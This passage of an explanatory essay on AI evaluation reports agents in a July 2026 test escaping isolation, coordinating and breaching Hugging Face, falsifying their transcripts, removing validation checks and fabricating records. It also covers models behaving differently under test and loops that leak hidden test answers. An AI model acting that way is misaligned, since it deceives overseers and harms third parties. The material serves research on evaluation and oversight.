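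METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour and 71-hour figures depend on how well METR detects cheating, because a run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success. The figure of over 270 hours doesn't depend on detection, but it is well beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR also believes prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both.

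270 hours would not mean 24 times the ability of 11.3 hours, even if the estimate were sound. Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

METR relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. These led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise places the model below the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The two judgements are not fully independent, since METR used OpenAI's scores and OpenAI had the right to review METR's post.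 METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks extend the range that METR can measure, but they don't settle how to count a run in which the model cheats. With human judges, a model has no automated scorer to exploit, but it could still learn to impress the judges, as assistants learn to impress their users.

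### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task asks an agent to exploit a particular software flaw and prove it by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of them communicated with one another, gained access to the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

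Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents had shared a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

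The scores could no longer measure what a single agent can do. The agents pooled their findings, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. If an agent had passed, its result might have depended on the work of hundreds of others, and an analyst could not have treated the 1,200 runs as independent.

A correct flag also stopped being evidence of skill. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most agents already had the correct flag through a shortcut but kept going because they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so it would have recorded the shortcut as a success, and the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores. The attack still belongs to the strategic regime because the agents chose their actions for the effect they expected on the score.

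Agents also looked for ways to alter their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. A transcript can serve the same purpose as an intervention ledger only if the agent cannot change it. The 7% figure is uncertain because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

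Faults in the test probably contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Only a cheating agent can pass an impossible task, so a developer who selects models by their scores on such tasks will select for cheating. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, and that the training then reinforced them.

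OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the software and system prompt of the public ChatGPT service. The company had deliberately left out some safeguards to see what its models were capable of, so a rate measured that way is weak evidence of how often customers would encounter the same behaviour.

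Other incidents have involved broadly similar interference. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a later OpenAI post about audits in which other AI agents search for faults in a model. The audits found some models that had removed validation checks blocking their progress and others that had fabricated records without telling the user.

### Why two systems can match on every test

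Even if nobody tampers with a test, its results may not carry over to ordinary use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes this argument formally. Let H_E be the set of interaction histories that can occur in evaluation E, and let z be anything the system observes that is correlated with being in that evaluation. Here θ stands for a full account of how a system behaves in every situation, and π_θ(a | h, z) is the probability that it takes action a after history h when it observes z. The theorem has three assumptions:

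- The evaluator observes behaviour only on H_E, which is finite.
- A system's behaviour may depend on z.
- Two different systems, θ and θ′, behave identically on H_E and differently elsewhere.

The probability that the evaluation produces a particular history, with observations o₁, …, o_t and actions a₁, …, a_t, is

P_θ(h) = ∫ P(z | E) ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) dz.

Only the last factor depends on the system, and it is the same for θ and θ′. Therefore

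P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every dataset D that the evaluation can produce,

and no analysis of D can tell the two systems apart.

The proof is short because the third assumption, that the two systems behave identically throughout the test, almost immediately implies that the test can't distinguish them. The practical question is whether developers build such systems.

Suppose two coding agents are meant to obey warnings such as "do not edit this file". Agent A ignores 1% of warnings everywhere. Agent B ignores 1% when the project looks artificial and 40% when it doesn't. Every test project looks artificial, but only 10% of real ones do.

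| | Warnings ignored in tests | Warnings ignored in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1% | 1% |
| Agent B | 1% | 36.1% |

Running a million more tests of the same kind would not separate the agents, but this is true only if the cue is perfectly reliable. If 5% of the test projects looked real, agent B would ignore about 59 warnings in 2,000 tests, compared with 20 for agent A, and the evaluator would notice the difference without knowing what the cue was.

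Santos-Grueiro simulated a similar pair of agents that had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. The test grids always had visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment grids did. One agent was careful everywhere, and the other took a risky shortcut when guardrails were scarce. Across 100,000 test episodes, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other failed 0.008% of the time. In deployment, they failed 0.024% and 48.4% of the time, respectively.

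Neither example requires the system to recognise explicitly that it is being tested. Agent B might have learned to be careful with tidy files because its training rewarded care there. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes this fragility from strategic dependence, where a system uses the cue to pursue different objectives in different settings. Fragility alone is poor generalisation, and behaviour is strategic only if training or planning selected it for its effect on the score. An evaluator who sees only the test results can't tell fragility from strategic dependence, and the theorem covers both.

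The size of the possible gap depends on how much the cue reveals. Let R be the setting, either test or use with equal probability, and let I(Z; R) be the mutual information between the cue and the setting. If V is the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any action, then

V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)).

A cue that identifies the setting perfectly carries about 0.69 nats of information (the unit used with natural logarithms). A cue that carries only 0.02 nats still allows the frequency of some behaviour to differ between settings by as much as 20 percentage points. If the cue carries no information, behaviour can't depend on the setting.

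### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is the usual term for a model recognising that it is being tested. Researchers look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or in the model's internal activity. Infobae reports a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations taken from anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. The models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, so models sometimes mistake real work for a test.

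All six models in this study behaved worse in the test than in real use, with success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower. Developers usually worry about the opposite, that models behave better when they notice a test. The researchers attribute the result to the models' guesses about the purpose of the test, which they say matter more than noticing it. When models guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model on guard against planted instructions may well treat a legitimate warning as one of them.

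The explanation is plausible but unproven. Nobody assigned the guesses at random, so the cases where models guessed wrong may also have been harder. The researchers also say their match between test cases and real ones is approximate.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic scores transcripts from its automated behavioural audits. An investigator reviews each transcript using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something people can read. A judge model then gives the transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

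These figures include awareness that the model never puts into words, which OpenAI's counts miss because they cover only written reasoning. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Readers therefore can't tell whether to expect Mythos 5.2 to behave better or worse in use than in the audit.

In a small outside experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured such an effect directly. It used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut built in to see whether the model takes it. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate of shortcuts by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Only the added line changed, so the cause is much clearer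 than in a comparison of tests with real use. But the experiment covers one environment, and peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative.

The result makes low rates of misbehaviour harder to interpret. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's set of honeypots, about a third of the rate for the next best model. Yet it took shortcuts on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws. It may be more honest than earlier models, better at recognising honeypots, or both. METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It took GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour as some reassurance that OpenAI would also detect something worse, but warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to hide them.

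Other developers' models also react to signs of testing or oversight. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise tests. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes an experiment in which researchers gave ten mostly older models a rule to follow in everyday dilemmas, and told them either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. Compliance differed between the two conditions by about 5 to 50 points, depending on the model, averaged over 32 values that the rule asked the models to set aside, such as sympathy. The experiment did not test whether models would detect monitoring themselves.

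### How other evidence narrows the gap

The theorem describes a worst case, and Santos-Grueiro does not claim that well-behaved models are deceptive or that tests are useless. A sceptic could add that training tends to find simple solutions, so it is unlikely to produce a model with separate behaviour for tests. Santos-Grueiro tried to answer this objection by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 1,500 examples to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model chose the right label every time on new prompts.

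This shows that such behaviour is easy to train on purpose, but not that ordinary training produces it. The behaviour also broke down when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The model then gave the right label only 15.9% of the time, and about two-thirds of its answers contained no valid label, so an evaluator who varied the wording would have noticed a problem. The measurements of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are better evidence that models come to depend on test cues without anyone intending it, but none of them shows the exact match on every test that the theorem assumes.

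Tests drawn from real use make it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator mixes equal numbers of test cases and real ones, and the best possible method of telling them apart would be right only 55% of the time. Then no behaviour could be more than 10 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. However, an evaluator can try only the methods available today, so the true limit may be higher. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can recognise even simulations built from anonymised real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. OpenAI also warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Ordinary use also includes few of the dangerous situations that safety tests are meant to cover.

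Evidence from internal representations adds a kind of data that the theorem leaves out. If the evaluator records a model's internal state sₜ at each step as well as its actions, two systems that act identically may still differ in

P(sₜ | h, z, θ).

In the coding example, agent B might have an internal signal for "this project looks artificial" that affects whether it obeys a warning, while agent A has none. Anthropic's readouts show that investigators can find candidates for such signals. Researchers have not shown that a model lacks such a signal when none is detected, or that a particular internal pattern guarantees good behaviour elsewhere. A readout also doesn't show what the model would have done without the signal. Suppressing the signal and rerunning the case would test that more directly.

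Monitoring after release records outcomes that no earlier test can contain. Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, with byte-for-byte identical pre-release records. Any rule that uses only those records must treat both members of a pair alike. If the rule abstains with probability r, it decides wrongly with probability at least (1 − r)/2 on one of the two. A rule that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time on one of them. The harmful deployments can differ from the safe ones in who uses the system or in delayed effects, so this limit applies even to a system that ignores test cues.

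Behera and Payal then added a monitor that uses fresh outcomes to estimate the rate of harm in each group of users. It approves the system only if the upper end of its estimate is below a threshold for every group, and stops it if the lower end is above the threshold for any group. After 20,000 attempted observations per deployment, the monitor met their standard for correct decisions in all 272 pairs. Under harder conditions, it often reached no decision. In a separate set of simulations, it became reliable within 20,000 observations in only 4 of 18 combinations of margin, group size and missing data.

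Small groups are the main difficulty. If a group makes up 2% of users, 20,000 observations include only about 400 of its members. At a harm rate of 15%, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so even a simple estimate can't reliably distinguish a rate of 17.5% from a threshold of 15%. The monitor also assumes that harm rates stay constant and that missing outcomes are unrelated to harm. All the data were synthetic. In real use, harmful deployments would hurt people while the monitor collected evidence.

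Developers can also monitor what a system does and writes before any harm occurs. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on the ExploitGym evaluation. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving the monitors to catch the same kinds of behaviour. Monitors that read a model's reasoning also depend on that reasoning staying candid. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the reasoning, since a model penalised for what it writes could learn to stop writing it without changing what it does.

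## Self-improving systems that produce their own evidence

A self-improving system can mislead its developers without tampering with their tests, because it may itself produce the evidence they rely on. Such a system proposes a change to its weights, prompts, tools or surrounding code, tests the change, and keeps it if the result looks better. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when the changes also make the system better at finding further changes.

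### When the system writes its own tests

Suppose a coding agent maintains a program that identifies leap years, and it wrongly believes that every fourth year is one. (1900 was not a leap year, because century years count only if they are divisible by 400.) Four parts of its improvement loop may come from inside:

- The data. The agent chooses which years to try. If it tries only years between 1904 and 2024, even a correct answer key won't expose the mistake.
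- The tests. The agent works out the expected answers from its own belief, so its test for 1900 expects a leap year and the faulty program passes.
- The judge. A copy of the same model reviews the program and approves it, because it has the same belief.
- The acceptance rule. The agent keeps a change if the program then passes more tests. If it can edit this rule too, it may exempt a correct test that the program keeps failing.

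How much a passed test should change anyone's confidence depends on the ratio

P(program passes | the belief is right) / P(program passes | the belief is wrong).

For tests that the agent derives from its belief, both probabilities are 1, so their ratio is 1 and no number of passes changes the odds. Checking a calendar for 1900 would reveal the error. Grounding doesn't require a person in the loop, because the agent could choose the years and write the code itself, as long as it looked up the answers.

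*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites two published cases of this failure. In a self-play study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of the model's outputs, while their accuracy against hidden answers stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task.

New tasks don't solve the problem if the new judge shares the old one's bias. Let b be the points that the loop's judge awards without good reason, for example for long answers, and let λ be the share of this bias that the outside judge has too. The outside judge then overstates the expected gain by

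λ · E[b(final system) − b(initial system)].

If the loop gains 10 undeserved points and the outside judge shares half the bias (λ = 0.5), the measured gain is 5 points too high. Using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee that λ is zero. In the self-play study, judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

Training on self-made data has a related limit, which *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* derives. Suppose a model produces outputs with distribution Q, and its successor R learns to predict those outputs. The successor's expected loss is

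H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the randomness of the old model's outputs, which R can't change, and D(Q‖R) measures how far R differs from Q. The loss is lowest when R equals Q, so the ideal successor is a copy. Real copies are worse because they learn from finite samples. If each generation simply adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, the chance that two random outputs differ shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/N per generation on average. With 100 samples, about 37% of that variety remains after 100 generations.

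Outside data can prevent this kind of isolation even if its share falls towards zero, provided the share doesn't fall too quickly. Suppose a share of each new generation comes from the true distribution and the rest copies the old model exactly. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t generations is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, which approaches zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size.

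### Why self-play in chess works

A chess program that trains against itself generates all its own games, but the rules of chess define checkmate. If the program overrates an attack, it will play the attack, lose some of those games, and lower its estimate. Its estimate of a position can differ from the result of the game, which could not happen in the leap-year example.

The rules determine the result of each game, but not which games are played. If neither side ever tries the move that refutes the attack, the mistake can persist no matter how many games they play. Testing only years after 1904 leaves the same gap.

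Like chess, mathematics and programming have outside checks. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof however confident the model is, and a clock measures how fast a program runs. General research ability is harder to evaluate because it has no comparable check. A system working on an unfamiliar problem may have to decide what to measure and improve its own evaluator along the way, and the parts of the evaluator it writes can't serve as an independent check on its work.

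### An experiment with closed and checked loops

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* also compares closed and checked loops directly. The researchers chose 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of zeros and ones, from a collection of 11,250. Each loop saw the first eight bits of a sequence and searched for rules that fitted them. It then had 14 rounds in which to add evidence and revise its choice. The three versions differed in where the new bits came from:

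| Source of new bits | Accuracy on 64 further bits | Hidden rules recovered | Average rounds to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's current best guess | 53.8% | 1 of 48 | 14.7 |
| The true rule, at random positions | 99.0% | 42 of 48 | 7.3 |
| The true rule, where the loop was least certain | 100% | 48 of 48 | 5.0 |

(The averages count a rule that the loop never found as 15 rounds.) In every round, all three loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so this agreement did not show which loop was failing. The closed loop ended close to the 50% expected from guessing.

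The result is almost inevitable, because the closed loop received no new information about the hidden rule, while the other two received a true bit in every round. Comparing the two checked loops is more informative. Asking about the most uncertain positions helped, but most of the gain came from having true answers.

The setting is artificial. The hidden rules are short, the checker never makes a mistake, and none of the loops contains a language model. All three loops searched through explicit programs, and the closed one still failed, so the experiment supports the need for outside evidence. It doesn't support the claim in the paper's full title that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", meaning the construction and testing of explicit models such as programs or equations. Other experiments in the paper test 26 language models, but on predicting sequences of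 digits, not on improving themselves.

### Who checks the improvement in published research

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorts them into three groups by who or what validates each improvement. In the first, a person reviews every change. In the second, an automatic signal judges the changes, while people audit the results and control deployment. In the third, the system validates and applies its changes without human review. The survey places nearly all the papers in the second group. Fully closed loops like those in the third are rare, especially ones that also rewrite their own evaluator.

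The survey ranks evaluators from formal proof checkers down to a model's unaided judgment of its own work, and finds that demonstrated improvement is strongest where the evaluator is strongest. It cites Huang and colleagues' finding that language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. In a study of literary translation, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and improved faithfulness to the original less consistently.

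The survey is more useful for showing what kinds of work exist than for measuring how much of each there is, because it sorted papers largely by keywords in titles and abstracts, with one person making corrections. It also can't cover work that AI companies don't publish, which may include the most advanced self-improvement loops.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng read full texts instead. They searched for papers up to October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement and found 114 with a working loop and an evaluation, of which 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving. The audit matches each claim with the evidence it needs:

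| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | A test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over rounds | An outside test at successive rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim this |
| The loop works reliably | Outside tests of at least two complete reruns | 20 of 90 |
| The system has become better at improving | Earlier and later improvers compared from the same start, with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that claim this |

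Of the 90 studies, 81 tested the final system, counting those with partial or unclear separation between development and testing. Only 33 compared it with an alternative that had the same budget. The equal budget matters because a loop that makes 1,000 attempts may beat its starting point simply by searching more. In 14 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of these reported no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

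A better final score can't establish the distinctively recursive claim in the last row of the table. Suppose any improver adds 0.1 to the score of a system in state A and 0.8 to the score of one in state B. If researchers observe the old improver at A and the new one at B, the new one looks far better, although the two are equally good. In a fair test, both improvers work on identical copies of one system. One of the four studies ran this test and found that the updated improver added 7.2 points, compared with 4.9 for the original. Researchers would need to repeat such comparisons over time to show that improvement is speeding up.

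The counts are uncertain because an AI assistant did the first round of coding. A person independently coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174. Among the 22 self-described recursive systems in the final sample, 45% tested on untouched tasks and 14% tested repeated runs. The 60% in the full count is therefore probably too high, but testing repeated runs is still less common than testing on untouched tasks.

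### Refusing to give a score

A system can also leave an evaluator with no evidence, because its behaviour determines which situations arise. A delivery robot that never uses the stairs produces no data on whether it can climb them. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, propose that the evaluator withhold a score in such cases.

A test of the idea used a simulated policy with 24 components at three levels of demand, giving 72 units to evaluate. Each unit had 15 batches of reference data from normal operation. A batch qualified if its support count, which reflects how much data the policy had produced there, was at least 12. A unit needed 14 qualifying batches to get a score, and 17 units did not have enough.

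A second check compares the reference data with current data, and both must qualify in the same batch. If the reference data do not qualify in batch 3 and the current data do not qualify in batch 9, each has 14 qualifying batches, but only 13 allow a comparison. One more unit failed this check, which left 54. An evaluator who found no faults in those 54 should report that, not 72 healthy units.

The protocol's other two steps limit what people conclude from the scores that remain. Decomposing means reporting each finding separately. For example, none of the 20 components tested with no fault present produced a stable false signal. Because that sample is small, the report gives an upper limit of 13.9% for the false-signal rate, at 95% confidence, and doesn't combine it with other results into a single pass or fail.

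Refreshing means collecting new reference data when conditions change. In the simulation, the alarms detected exogenous drift in demand. They went off for 29 of the 30 fault-free batches whose demand differed from the reference data, and for none of the 15 whose demand matched it. Counting these as false alarms would give a rate of 64% across all 45 batches.

The thresholds suit one simulator, and the simulated policy does not improve itself. The test of refreshing reused the original reference data, so it doesn't show that new data would repair an outdated reference. Zhu and Chang also acknowledge that refusal may leave missing scores clustered in rare situations, where people would then rely on parts of the system that nobody has evaluated.

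### Hidden test sets as gates

Developers can check a self-improving system against outside evidence by letting it keep a change only if the new version does well on a hidden test set. The system learns only whether its change was accepted, but each decision still reveals something about the test set.

Suppose the hidden test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and a program submits a list of 100 answers. It then flips each answer in turn, and the gate accepts the new list only if the score rises. Each decision reveals the right answer to one question, so after 100 decisions the program knows every answer without having been shown any. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a system can learn from accept and reject decisions to predict the gate, so keeping the test secret offers less protection the more the gate is used.

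Repeated testing in a loop can also make a test's scores less reliable when the loop isn't designed to extract answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analyze a loop that makes 99 proposals, none better than the original, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If chance affects every score independently, the loop accepts 4.2 changes on average. With normally distributed errors, the final score exceeds the first by about 2.5 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 4 points, the score appears to rise by 10 points even though the system hasn't improved.

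Real self-improvement loops usually overfit less than worst-case theory predicts, because all versions answer the same questions and make similar errors. Studies of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, also found less overfitting than the theory predicts.

Nakajima (2026), in *Regimes*, reports results from a loop with such a gate. The task was to answer questions about long chat histories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and the same model wrote proposed repairs to the system, mostly changes to its instructions. A repair first had to pass safety checks and help on 50 practice questions. The loop then kept it if accuracy on 100 held-out questions didn't fall. Nakajima ran the loop on five random selections from a pool of 500 questions:

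| Run | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Repairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 82% | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 77% | 83% | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 71% | 76% | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 78% | 79% | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Accuracy rose in every run, but only the fourth run's gain remains statistically significant after correcting for testing five runs. The fifth run kept the most repairs and gained the least. Its gate accepted any repair that didn't lower the score, even though chance moves these scores by roughly 2 to 4 points. Nakajima recommends a stricter threshold and a rule for stopping when progress levels off.

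According to the abstract, the held-out gate rejected many overfitted repairs, but in the detailed counts it rejected only 2 of the 44 repairs the model wrote. Of the others, 1 failed the initial checks, 27 failed on the practice questions, and the loop kept 14. The held-out questions were still useful for measuring progress. In an earlier run, accuracy rose by 18 points on the practice questions but by only 4 on the held-out ones.

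The final accuracies come from the same 100 questions that the gate used, so they don't meet the audit's standard, which requires tasks that weren't used for selection. The bias is probably small, since the gate rejected so few repairs. Each run left 350 questions in the pool that could have provided a clean final test. Nakajima also created the software that the paper demonstrates. The software logs every diagnosis, proposal and decision, so an outsider with the log could check how often the loop used the held-out questions.

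### The reusable holdout

In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to make a hidden test last longer. A developer measures a change on visible data, and an automatic procedure compares this score with the score on the hidden data. If the two are within a set tolerance, the developer gets back only the visible score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden cases. Otherwise, the developer gets the hidden score with random noise added. In Nakajima's earlier run, the procedure would have replaced the 18-point gain with a figure near 4.

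With high probability, every reported score stays close to the true score in the wider population, even if the developer chooses each change after seeing all the earlier results. This guarantee holds until the two scores have disagreed a certain number of times. A larger hidden set raises that limit, but once it is reached, the developer needs fresh data.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe REUSE, a recent method by Sun and colleagues that applies this reasoning to self-improving systems. In live experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under existing methods were not real improvements, compared with none under REUSE.

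Neither method helps if the system changes the population it is tested on, which calls for a protected holdout like the hospital's unscored patients.

### Better scores from a worse system

Even a gate that leaks nothing can approve harmful changes if its test is incomplete. Moser and colleagues prove that no fully automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it. A time limit on the test rules out this worst case, because the program can't finish simulating the gate before its time is up.

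But a time limit creates a different problem. Suppose a system can solve all ten tasks in a test, but none within the limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes it fast enough to pass one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates it scores 5, and the gate has correctly recorded an improvement every time, but the system now solves five tasks instead of ten. This can happen without any cheating, and keeping the test secret would not prevent it. Moser and colleagues suggest an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

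AI companies can drift in the same way when they direct their research towards public benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six developers, 51 groups of customers and up to 13 benchmarks over 40 rounds. Every model has six abilities, such as coding, safety and communication, and each benchmark weights them differently. Developers start with a rough idea of these weights, refine it whenever a score differs from what they expected, and invest accordingly. Scores rise faster than customer satisfaction, even without cheating, when benchmarks reward a different mix of abilities from the one customers need and developers discover which investments raise scores fastest.

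The researchers compared public benchmarks with private ones that withhold the questions and scoring weights. Private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on which abilities they rewarded. For example, if customers mainly need clear communication, a private test that gives more credit for coding will be harder to game but will still measure the wrong thing.

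Scores in the simulation can also rise by chance. Each developer publishes its best result so far, so repeated noisy measurements raise that result even if the model stays the same.

Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. They set the customers' needs by hand and built in a mismatch between those needs and the benchmarks, so the gap is partly an assumption. The more useful finding is that secrecy can widen the gap. Researchers could check this by comparing public and private scores with the experience of real customers.

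## How to tell the regimes apart and what each safeguard can show

An evaluator often doesn't know which regime a deployed system is in. The seven cases offer some guidance, because they differ in what the system changes and in who responds.

| Case | What the system changes | Who responds | Regime | What the naive score gets wrong | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical risk scores | Treatment | Doctors | Performative | A useful score can look inaccurate and a harmful one accurate | Randomly chosen patients without a score |
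| Recommendation and search | What people see | Readers, sometimes publishers | Performative, or strategic if publishers write for the ranking | Items look better because more people saw them | Random choices with recorded probabilities |
| Forecasts of public events | Nothing, until people act on them | Depositors, traders, governments | Exogenous at first | Scores on past events leave out the effect of publishing | Events settled before the forecast, or a forecast for each possible decision |
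| Lending and trading | Applications and prices | Applicants and rival traders | Strategic, though trading can be merely performative | Old records describe people who had not yet responded | Experiments that measure the response |
| Assistants trained on approval | Users' beliefs and tastes | Users and the training process | Performative, then strategic once ratings guide training | Approval passes for quality | Delayed ratings, outside checkers and new users |
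| Agents under test | The scorer, or their own behaviour during tests | The agent | Strategic | Cheating passes for skill, or good conduct in tests for good conduct in use | Records the agent can't edit, and monitoring in use |
| Self-improving systems | Their own data, tests and judges | The improvement loop | Strategic if the loop selects changes by their score | Agreement with the system's own tests passes for progress | Tests and judges from outside the loop |

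In the clinical case, patients the system never scores still have an outcome to observe, such as whether they had a stroke. But if an agent never attempts a task, there is no result to score, so an evaluator can't hold out untouched cases and has to rely on evidence the agent could not alter.

Random assignment is usually enough in an experiment on readers of a news site, but an experiment on loan applicants also has to control what the applicants know about the rule.

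### Randomising the prediction

Suppose a bank labels some borrowers "risky" and others "safe", and 30% of the risky borrowers default compared with 10% of the safe ones. *Actions Have Consequences* points out that developers train a classifier to separate cases that differ, so one would expect such a gap even if the labels had no effect.

The paper's remedy is to assign predictions at random. Each case gets one of two predictions by a fair coin toss, people act on it as they normally would, and the evaluator records the outcome. A chi-squared test then compares the outcome counts in the two groups with those expected if the prediction made no difference. An organisation can do this while it is still collecting data, before it has trained a model.

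Let α₀ and α₁ be the event rates under the two predictions. At the usual 5% significance level, the paper estimates the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 · [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

| Event rates under the two predictions | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 12% and 40% | 19 |
| 10% and 12% | about 1,880 |
| 50% and 51% | about 19,200 |

These numbers are too low for planning a study. The formula gives the sample size at which the average result just reaches the significance threshold, so a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many cases.

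For any budget, some effects are too small to detect. The paper calls the combinations of rates where this happens "regions of indistinguishability". It concludes that if a model's effects may be subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, deploying the model may be inappropriate unless another method can detect its influence.

Most of the paper's experiments use ordinary datasets to which the researchers added influence artificially. The exception is a dataset from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop, which had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but the test detected no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in 9% of random samples of 10,000 and 52% of random samples of 100,000. An item's position isn't really a prediction,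 so this result is better evidence of the test's sensitivity than of how predictions influence people.

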